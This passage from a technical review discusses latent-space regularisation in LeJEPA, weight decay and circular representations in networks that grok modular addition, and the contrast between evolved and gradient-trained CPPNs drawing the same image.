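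Matching only means, variances and correlations would not be enough. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of points arranged in an X, whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and each have a standard Gaussian distribution. But projecting the points onto one arm of the X puts half of them exactly at zero, which the test detects.

### The case for a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun want embeddings that suit tasks not known in advance. A linear probe with a penalty $\alpha$ on its squared weights recovers a fraction $s/(s+\alpha)$ of the target along each principal direction of the embeddings, where $s$ is the sum of the squared embeddings along that direction. With $\alpha = 5$ and $s = 10$ in both of two directions, the probe recovers 67% of any target. If $s$ is instead 15 in one direction and 5 in the other, it recovers 75% along the first and 50% along the second. Equal spread therefore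 gives the best worst-case result. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for two kinds of nonlinear probe, the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of bias among distributions with the same total variance.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that real tasks are not worst cases. In the example, the unequal embeddings are better for any target that varies along the first direction. If useful tasks tend to depend on the same few directions, equal spread gives lower accuracy than unequal spread could.

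LeJEPA does about as well as earlier methods with a simpler recipe. A linear classifier on the frozen features of a large LeJEPA encoder reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Das and Chaudhari list 79.3% for an earlier JEPA of the same size and 79.8% for iBOT, which used a much smaller network. LeJEPA also successfully trained about 50 network architectures on ImageNet-10, a ten-category subset, and reached between 91.5% and 95% with each.

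### Comparisons with untrained networks

High accuracy does not show how much training contributed, because even an untrained network can produce useful features. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (Major, Razmadze and Shavit, 2026) therefore compares seven self-supervised methods with an untrained encoder of the same architecture. Each encoder was frozen, and only a linear output layer was trained. The data were time series, such as sensor readings, so the results may not apply to images.

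LeJEPA had the highest accuracy on five of nine classification data sets. On one set of handwriting recordings, its accuracy was more than three times that of the untrained encoder. But on all seven forecasting data sets, its error was higher than the untrained encoder's, and up to twice as high. Major and colleagues suggest that SIGReg separates classes well but discards the continuous detail that forecasting needs. The choice of views could also explain the poor forecasts. LeJEPA often collapsed with the usual views, so they used views that differed in fine detail, which trained it to ignore such detail.

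The other methods had mixed results too. Across all seven methods, the pretrained encoder beat the untrained one in 29 of 63 classification comparisons and only 9 of 49 forecasting comparisons. Pretraining helped more often in anomaly detection, where the pretrained encoder did better in 54% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the score.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ran a similar comparison on photographs. Two of them had introduced LeJEPA, so this is not an independent test. They trained linear probes to detect annotated properties of the photographs, such as whether the object is unusually small. On the nine properties with enough examples, every trained encoder clearly outperformed both an untrained network and raw pixels, and LeJEPA did best on eight.

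The comparison between trained encoders may favour LeJEPA. Klindt and colleagues used all 64 dimensions of its regularised output but only the top 64 principal components of the others, which discarded a larger share of their information. A linear probe also cannot show that individual coordinates are meaningful, because if the embeddings are rotated, a probe with rotated weights makes the same predictions.

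Embeddings can also be well spread and still contain little useful information. *LeAVJEPA* (2026) trained a model on video and sound with several values of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the accuracy of a linear probe from roughly 65–70% to about 13%. At the higher value, the model no longer gave matching embeddings to different views of the same clip, but the embeddings had not collapsed, since their spread was nearly unchanged.

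### How Gaussian the embeddings become

SIGReg can miss severe dimensional collapse. Das and Chaudhari took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, confined them to a random 48-dimensional subspace, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. These batches scored better than any of 1,000 batches drawn from a 64-dimensional Gaussian. When they confined the embeddings to 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches still passed the test.

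The collapse is hard to see because each random direction lies partly inside the subspace, and to a similar degree. If Gaussian embeddings fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, with their total variance unchanged, the variance along a random direction itself varies from one direction to another, by

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

This is 0.010 for $r = 48$ and $d = 64$. In a batch of 256, sampling error alone produces a variation of about $2/256$, or 0.008. A larger batch reduces this error, but using more directions doesn't. With 1,024 embeddings, the error fell to 0.002 and SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

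Das and Chaudhari adjusted these embeddings directly, and training a network might not lead to the same failure. But they also found that trained LeJEPA embeddings had an effective dimension well below the nominal one. Klindt and colleagues found a smaller gap in a model with 64-dimensional embeddings, where the effective dimension was 91% of the maximum. SIGReg is less sensitive in higher dimensions, which may explain part of the difference.

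The choice of layer also matters. LeJEPA applies SIGReg after a small extra network called a projector, but people usually keep the features from before it. Klindt and colleagues measured the distance from a Gaussian as 0.005 after the projector and 0.25 before it, compared with 0.00003 for a true Gaussian sample. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also reports that the retained features are far from Gaussian. Theorems that assume Gaussian embeddings therefore don't apply directly to the features that people usually interpret.

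Das and Chaudhari argue that a perfect isotropic Gaussian would be undesirable because a vector's length would be independent of its direction. The prediction error for an image is proportional to $\rho^2D$, where $\rho$ is the length of its embeddings and $D$ measures how much their directions differ across views of the image. Training can reduce this error by giving ambiguous images shorter embeddings. These images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

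They tested this with their own regulariser, which controls lengths and directions separately. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories, SIGReg reached an accuracy of 78.9%. Their regulariser reached 80.0% with a stricter Gaussian constraint than SIGReg's, which also required lengths and directions to be independent, as in a true Gaussian. Without the independence requirement, it reached 81.0%.

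The embeddings' lengths were also informative. A linear probe on an encoder trained with the final version of their regulariser correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet-1k validation images, but 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings. Length can therefore serve as a rough measure of how clear an image is, and this interpretation doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

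### Why the axes remain undetermined

Neither part of the LeJEPA loss depends on how the axes are oriented. Suppose we rotate every embedding $u$ to $Qu$. The distances between views stay the same, and so does the prediction error. For SIGReg, the projection onto a direction $a$ becomes

$$a\cdot(Qu) = (Q^\top a)\cdot u.$$

Projecting embeddings rotated by $Q$ onto a direction $a$ gives the same numbers as projecting the original embeddings onto $Q^\top a$. SIGReg samples its directions uniformly at random, so $a$ and $Q^\top a$ are equally likely, and the expected SIGReg loss is the same for every rotation, even if the embeddings are not Gaussian. Any preference for particular axes must come from something else, such as the optimiser.

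The Gaussian constraint does rule out other transformations. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that a JEPA with a learned predictor and no such constraint can apply any invertible linear map to its embeddings and still predict perfectly. These maps include the stretching that made cosine similarities arbitrary in the recommender model. If the embeddings must be isotropic, the only linear maps left are rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles.

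The distribution alone does not rule out nonlinear changes. For example, if we rotate each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, we get a spiral-like distortion, but the distribution is still exactly Gaussian. The prediction error penalises such distortions.

Klindt and colleagues proved this for data generated by $N$ independent standard Gaussian factors $z$. The second view of each example has the factors

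$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. If the embeddings are also exactly Gaussian and have $N$ dimensions, the prediction error is at least $2(1-\rho)N$. It reaches this minimum only if the embeddings are a rotation or reflection of the true factors.

Nonlinear functions of the factors are harder to predict from one view to the other. With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81. Minimising the prediction error therefore removes the nonlinear parts. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data because the paired views provide extra information. Even with that information, the rotation remains unknown.

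In simulations with up to 2,048 Gaussian factors, a linear map from the embeddings explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the factors. The results were worse when the factors were not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, the angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variance in the embeddings. When they used angles recorded while the arm carried out a task, they explained at most 50%. These recordings violated several of the theorem's assumptions, so the shape of the distribution may not be the only cause of the drop.

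Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of data sources they consider, Gaussian factors are the only ones with this guarantee. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that this result doesn't hold for every kind of factor, and argues that the target distribution should reflect the shape of the space the factors lie in. For example, viewing directions lie on a sphere and pairs of joint angles lie on a torus.

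An unknown rotation matters when someone wants to read or change a single factor, but not in tasks that depend only on distances, such as planning a straight path through the latent space to a goal. Zheng and colleagues use DSReg, which favours few dependencies between latent coordinates and observed variables, to find the missing rotation after LeJEPA has finished training. The encoder stays the same, but the guarantee holds only if LeJEPA has already recovered the factors up to a rotation.

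## Weight decay and circular representations in modular addition

Unlike the KL penalty and SIGReg, which act directly on latent vectors, weight decay acts only on a network's weights, but it can still change how the network arranges its latent space. The best-studied example is modular addition, a task small enough that researchers have worked out much of how trained networks compute the answer.

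Addition modulo $p$ means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, $p = 12$ and 10 + 3 = 1. The sums fill a table with $p$ rows and $p$ columns. Researchers train a network on some of the cells and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

### Delayed generalisation

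In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks can learn the rule behind such a table long after memorising the training cells. Their networks were small transformers, which use attention to combine information from different input positions. In their best-known run, they trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up. They named this delayed rise in test accuracy grokking.

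Power and colleagues found that on a harder table, for combining permutations of five objects, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring in which each step added 8. Such structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. However, they left weight decay out of the division run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

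### Adding on a clock

Placing numbers on a circle is useful for modular addition because angles add in the same way as hours on a clock. The circular algorithm places each number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is the number of turns around the circle when counting from 0 to $p$. On an ordinary clock, $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so each hour is 30 degrees.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine. The number 10, at 300 degrees, becomes (0.5, −0.87), and 3, at 90 degrees, becomes (0, 1). The sum formulas combine them:

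$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

The result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The angles add up to 390 degrees, but a full turn leaves the point where it was, so computing the remainder needs no separate step.

To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The correct answer, hour 1, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, hours 0 and 2, get 0.87, which is only slightly lower. Adding a second circle with a different frequency widens this gap. With $k = 5$, each hour is a step of 150 degrees, so the neighbours score −0.87 on the second circle. The scores from both circles add up to 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other.

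### The circles in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on addition modulo 113 with weight decay, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its outputs.

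They then tested whether the network depended on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the outputs increased the loss considerably, while removing all frequencies except these five cut it by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that the output layer reads, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. These interventions are much stronger evidence that the network uses the frequencies than a plot of the numbers' embeddings.

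Four networks trained from other random seeds used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies. No frequency suits the task better than another, because for a prime $p$, multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant changes the frequencies but keeps every sum correct. The order of the numbers around a circle is therefore not identifiable, even when every run learns the same algorithm.

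Nanda and colleagues also followed the main run through training. They measured how well the network did with only the five final frequencies in its outputs, and how much it suffered on the training data without them. This divided the run into three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the final frequencies.
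- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on those frequencies more and more, although the training and test losses stayed flat.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss suddenly fell.

Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, cleanup, after the network had formed the circular algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that interferes with the general one until cleanup.

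### Changing the penalty

When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, the network never grokked. Its training performance didn't come to depend on particular frequencies either, which suggests that the circular algorithm never formed. Weaker weight decay slowed grokking. When they trained on 60% or more of the addition table, the network with weight decay still generalised, but without a delay.

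Dropout led to grokking in all three seeds when it switched off 20% or 50% of the hidden units, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. The embeddings of the dropout networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The choice of regulariser can therefore affect the form of the representation as well as whether the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages redundancy, though these networks may also have needed more training.

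Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, separated memorisation from generalisation by replacing 10% of the training labels with random numbers. No rule can predict these labels, so a network can only memorise them. They trained a two-layer network without attention on 80% of the table, with four strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Test cells |
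|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | generalises well |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

The second row shows that a network can learn the general rule and still memorise exceptions. Stronger weight decay eliminated this memorisation, and even stronger decay prevented learning altogether.

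*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes in more detail, with 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Some networks only memorised the training data, some generalised, some learned the training data and then forgot it, and some never fitted it. In the paper's examples, weight decay of about 0.00003 gave memorisation, 0.0001 gave generalisation and 0.001 gave forgetting. The learning rate also differed between these examples, and it affects the outcome too, since the network that never fitted the data had moderate weight decay but a very high learning rate.

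*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also reports grokking without weight decay, this time on handwritten digits instead of division. The network generalised by about step one million, but its test accuracy had declined by step ten million. Weight decay made this late decline much smaller.

Nanda and colleagues cite Thilak and others, who attribute some cases of grokking without a regularisation penalty to an optimiser instability that may act as an implicit regulariser.

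The size of the weights also affects the delay. According to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), the training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but the test loss is low only when they are neither too small nor too large. A network with overly large weights can therefore memorise its data quickly and generalise only once its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. In a single run reported in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a network with starting weights five times the standard size memorised sums modulo 17 within about 400 steps, but took about 10,500 to reach 90% test accuracy.

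### What weight decay contributes

The wave shape itself seems to come from the task. Wang and colleagues derive it from statistics of the training table. Adding 1 to either input moves the answer one place around the circle, and waves are the patterns that change only in phase under such a shift. Early in training, when the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron therefore grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

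A neuron in this network has one set of weights for each input and one for the output. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ now be the amplitudes of a given frequency in these three sets, and suppose their phases are aligned. With weight decay $\lambda$ and a positive constant $C$, the input amplitude $u$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = C\,vw - \lambda u,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. If all three equal $m$, the rate is $Cm^2 - \lambda m$, which is positive only if $m > \lambda/C$. With $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a frequency that starts at 0.12 grows, while one that starts at 0.08 dies out. Weight decay sets the threshold, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies are above it.

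He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that frequencies can compete without weight decay. They analyse training from small random weights with no penalty, and find that the winning frequency in each neuron is the one that starts with the largest amplitude and the best-aligned phases. In experiments that trained on the full table of sums modulo 23, every neuron ended up with a single frequency. No sums were held out for testing, so generalisation can't have selected the frequencies.

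With a quarter of the table withheld and strong weight decay, the network first memorised the training data, using neurons that contained several frequencies. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies, and the test loss fell. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, by contrast, the final frequencies played no part in memorisation. The two networks had different architectures and different amounts of data, so both accounts could be correct.

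Networks can therefore form circles without weight decay. But with limited data, weight decay can help to produce the circles as well as remove a memorised solution that hides them. The transformer trained without weight decay showed no sign of a hidden circular algorithm. Weight decay helped to drive the change from memorisation to the circular algorithm, sped it up, and then removed what remained of the memorised solution.

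### Similar circles, different calculations

Two networks with circular embeddings may still add numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose constant attention gave both numbers equal weight. Both learned addition modulo 59 and had almost perfectly circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, and the other used a new one, the Pizza.

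The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, which is also 1 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, like opposite slices of a pizza.

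The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. But it has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores for a candidate $c$ show the difference:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

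The extra factor in the Pizza score is the length of the midpoint vector, so the network should be less confident when the inputs are far apart on the circle. The constant-attention network showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle could compensate for pairs that another handled badly.

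They also measured how similarly the outputs responded to small changes in the two inputs. The similarity was 99% for constant attention and 33% for ordinary attention. They then mixed the two types of attention in different proportions and found a sharp transition between the patterns. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to show the Clock pattern.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had circular embeddings by a strict criterion. Others had embeddings arranged along lines or more complicated curves.

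Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. Earlier work had found that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If both waves have the same phase $\phi$, then

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

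The brackets contain the coordinates of the two points' sum, which is twice their midpoint. So every neuron with this frequency receives the same two numbers, which are the ones the Pizza algorithm uses.

They checked this on networks released by Zhong and colleagues. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the inputs filled a disc when plotted on those components. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, needed four components and produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that all these networks approximate one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders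 when divided by several other numbers.

This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary attention leads to the pure Clock algorithm. But matching geometry in the first layer doesn't explain why the networks responded so differently to changes in their inputs, so their calculations may still differ. A circular plot of the embeddings can't show which algorithm a network uses, because the same circles can lead to a disc or a torus in the next layer and are compatible with both scoring formulas.

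A plot can also fail to show circles that are present. Networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using the wrong Fourier transform, the tool that splits a pattern into waves. The standard transform takes the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when each nonzero number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, a few frequencies were enough to describe the embeddings of a transformer trained modulo 113.

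### When the smallest weights generalise

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains the long delay with the two-weight model from the beginning of the report, which predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has 1 + 1 = 2 as its only training example. Training quickly moves the weights from (−1, 1) to about (0, 2), which fits the example but fails on other sums. Weight decay then moves them along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly.

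The loss pulls both weights equally, so only weight decay changes the difference between them. If the penalty is $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and the steps are very small, the difference shrinks as

$$w_1 - w_2 = -2e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the time needed to generalise. Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly when the weight decay and the steps are very small. Once they have memorised the data, they stay close to the set of perfect fits and move along it in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction best during grokking. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the smallest weights overall.

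Smaller weights don't always generalise better. The weights (2, 0) also fit the training example, and if the true rule doubled the first number, weight decay would move the model away from it.

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask for which tasks the solutions with the smallest weights generalise. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, and a modular addition table is one example. For a network with one hidden layer, they consider the solutions that give the correct answer a fixed lead over the others on every training cell, and select those with the smallest weights. Many solutions can tie, so they look at the least accurate one.

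Even this worst solution generalises for finite abelian groups, whose operations behave like addition in that the order of the inputs doesn't matter and every step can be undone. Examples include modular addition and bitwise XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. If the training set is a fixed fraction of the cells, chosen at random, the worst solution's test accuracy approaches 100% as the table grows.

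The proof uses the circular algorithm, which solves the whole table with roughly $\log p$ frequencies and fairly small weights. The smallest-weight solutions therefore have weights no larger than these, and networks with such small weights can produce only a limited variety of tables. Any given table that is wrong in a fixed fraction of cells will almost certainly be wrong in some training cell, and there are few enough such tables that none of them fits all the training cells.

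For a Latin square chosen uniformly at random, no learning method can do well from a fixed fraction of a large table, because the training cells leave too many ways to fill in the rest. Weight decay therefore can't help with most Latin squares. The theory also does not settle what happens for groups in which the order of the inputs matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. In experiments on tables of size 64 with 30% of the cells for training, the median test accuracy was 100% for XOR, 95% for modular addition and 87% for a polygon group. Gu and colleagues did only six runs of each and did not check whether training had reached the smallest weights.

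They also renamed the inputs and outputs of addition modulo 97 at random, which destroys any visible pattern in the table. All 30 networks trained on these tables still grokked, with a median final accuracy of 100%, whereas 24 networks trained on irregular Latin squares never did better than chance. A renamed table has the same circles as ordinary addition, but the numbers go around them in an order an observer wouldn't know to look for.

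The theorem concerns accuracy, so it doesn't imply that every smallest-weight solution contains circles. Circles also aren't always the natural form. For XOR, the corresponding waves take only the values 1 and −1, so each circle reduces to two points.

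## Two networks that draw the same skull

A network trained on modular addition is useful only if it can answer sums it has never seen, and only some internal arrangements allow that. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with no unseen cases, drawing a single picture when every pixel is in the training data. It compares two networks that draw nearly the same skull. One came from a website where people bred pictures they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent.

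The two networks work very differently inside. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to produce good outputs from badly organised parts, which may limit how well they generalise and learn new things. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They use the term "representational optimism" for the opposite assumption, that better performance brings better internal representations.

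### Neurons as pictures

Both networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour. Its inputs are the horizontal position $x$ and the vertical position $y$, both between −1 and 1, the distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the image, so each network draws only one image.

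The same procedure works for any neuron inside the network. Its activation at every pixel forms another picture, which shows everything the neuron does. In larger networks, researchers have to infer a neuron's role from a sample of inputs, but here they can see its response to every input.

The neurons use several activation functions, including sine waves and the Gaussian bump $2e^{-x^2}-1$. The bump equals 0.56 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$, so a neuron that applies it to the horizontal position draws a pattern with matching left and right halves. A later neuron that receives only symmetric patterns also draws a symmetric one, whatever its weights are. A few symmetric neurons near the input can therefore make the whole image symmetric.

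### Breeding images on Picbreeder

On the website, Picbreeder, a user who started from scratch saw 15 images drawn by small random CPPNs and chose one or more as parents. The software then mutated or combined the parents' networks to draw the next 15 images. Users could publish an image they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made the changes. It altered weights and added neurons and connections, so the networks, which began small, grew over the generations. Users had no set target, so someone breeding an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared.

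Left–right symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth also came before the skull. Kumar and colleagues think this order matters because later changes could build on the existing symmetry.

### The same image from gradient descent

The evolved network is irregular, and some of its connections skip over many neurons. Kumar and colleagues converted it to an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation, adding neurons that pass a value on wherever a connection skipped layers. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colours at all 65,536 pixels.

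In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular, finely detailed patchwork, and the two sides of the image match only in the output.

The evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other neurons repeat them. This is weaker evidence of good organisation than the symmetry is, because the repeats come from the conversion. A fully connected network that starts from random weights will hardly ever contain two identical neurons, so it would have many distinct patterns even if all of them were orderly.

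Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. The evolved apple network draws the body and the stem separately and combines them later, while the trained one mixes them throughout. Networks with only ReLU units were disorganised too, so the unusual activation functions are not the cause.

### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues used weight sweeps to see how the parts of each network contribute to the image. In this causal intervention, they varied one weight over a range of values, kept the others fixed and watched how the image changed.

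In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, sweeping a single weight usually distorted the image and broke its symmetry. Even a weight that changed the apple's size changed its stem too. Kumar and colleagues selected which sweeps to show, but they describe the selection as broadly representative and have published all the sweeps.

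Two networks can draw the same image but respond differently when a weight changes. Suppose the brightness of an image should equal $|x|$, the distance from the vertical centre line. One network computes this with a single neuron. Another sums the outputs of two ReLU neurons, one that outputs $x$ on the right half and 0 elsewhere, and one that outputs $-x$ on the left half and 0 elsewhere. If we raise the outgoing weight in the single-neuron network from 1 to 1.5, the brightness at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the two-neuron network, raising one outgoing weight by the same amount brightens only one side.

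Kumar and colleagues would call the two-neuron version fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected, redundant pieces. A representation is entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other, as when the size of the apple affects its stem. A fractured entangled representation is both. In a unified factored representation, each concept appears once and independent concepts can change separately. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that the evolved networks approach. They give no numerical score for either term, so they compare networks by looking at the pictures.

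### Whether a change of basis would reveal order

The trained network might be better organised than it looks from its individual neurons. In the two-neuron example, the sum of the neurons is $|x|$, which is symmetric, and their difference is $x$. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees therefore turns two one-sided patterns into one symmetric pattern and one simple slope.

Kumar and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways, first by applying PCA to each layer of the trained skull network and drawing the principal components as pictures. These looked slightly more orderly than the pictures of individual neurons, but nothing like those from the evolved network. PCA would have found the symmetric pattern in the two-neuron example. But if one of the two neurons gave values twice as large, neither principal component would be exactly symmetric, although a weighted sum of the neurons would still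 give $|x|$. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that PCA is only one of many possible changes of basis.

They also swept along random directions instead of single weights, changing a whole column of a weight matrix at once. This is equivalent to changing a single weight after randomly rotating the matrix. The evolved network's image still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still became distorted. This is good evidence that the trained network isn't just a rotated copy of the evolved one, because a random direction is just as random after a rotation.

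This test doesn't show that the trained network lacks an orderly basis of its own. In the two-neuron example, a random change to the outgoing weights keeps the image symmetric only if both weights change by the same amount, which almost never happens. A layer can pass the test only if nearly everything in it is symmetric.

A more informative test would search each layer for the weighted sum of neurons with the most symmetric picture, and repeat the search in an untrained network for comparison. The last hidden layer should contain a nearly symmetric sum, since the output is computed from sums of its neurons. The test would show how much earlier such a sum appears.

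### What could have caused the difference

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) attributes fractured representations to the indeterminacy of latent spaces. Indeterminacy explains why disorganised solutions exist, but not why gradient descent would end up at one.

The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two networks differ in many ways. The evolved network grew from a small one, has few connections and descends from networks whose images people selected without a fixed goal. The trained network had its full size and a fixed target from the start, and each neuron was connected to every neuron in the next layer. The description of its training mentions no weight decay or other penalty, although gradient descent with weight decay has learned orderly circular representations for modular addition.

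The choice of image also favours the evolved network. That network happened to draw the skull, so we know that a small, orderly network can draw it. There might be no such network for a picture from another source.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed target images from Picbreeder, without people choosing among the results. The evolved networks had far more neurons and connections than the originals. NEAT still grew them from small networks, so growth alone doesn't guarantee a compact result. The experiment also suggests that a fixed target can do harm even without gradient descent, though size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

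The pattern of connections seems to matter too. When Kumar and colleagues trained new weights in the skull's original, unconverted network, all three runs got stuck and failed to draw the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success with a converted network. They kept the weights that encode the evolved wiring and retrained the rest, and many of the resulting neurons were symmetric. The result depended on the training settings, and the network was less orderly than the evolved one. Still, gradient descent can produce some of the symmetry if it starts with the right connections.

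Do and colleagues also found a method that doesn't need the evolved wiring. They trained a fully connected network, removed neurons whose pictures closely resembled another neuron's in the same layer, retrained it and repeated the process. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed between images.

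To measure the effect, they changed each non-zero weight by a fixed amount and used a vision-language model to judge whether the image still showed the object. The score is the share of weights for which the object was still recognisable to the model. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while the similarity-based method always scored above 0.

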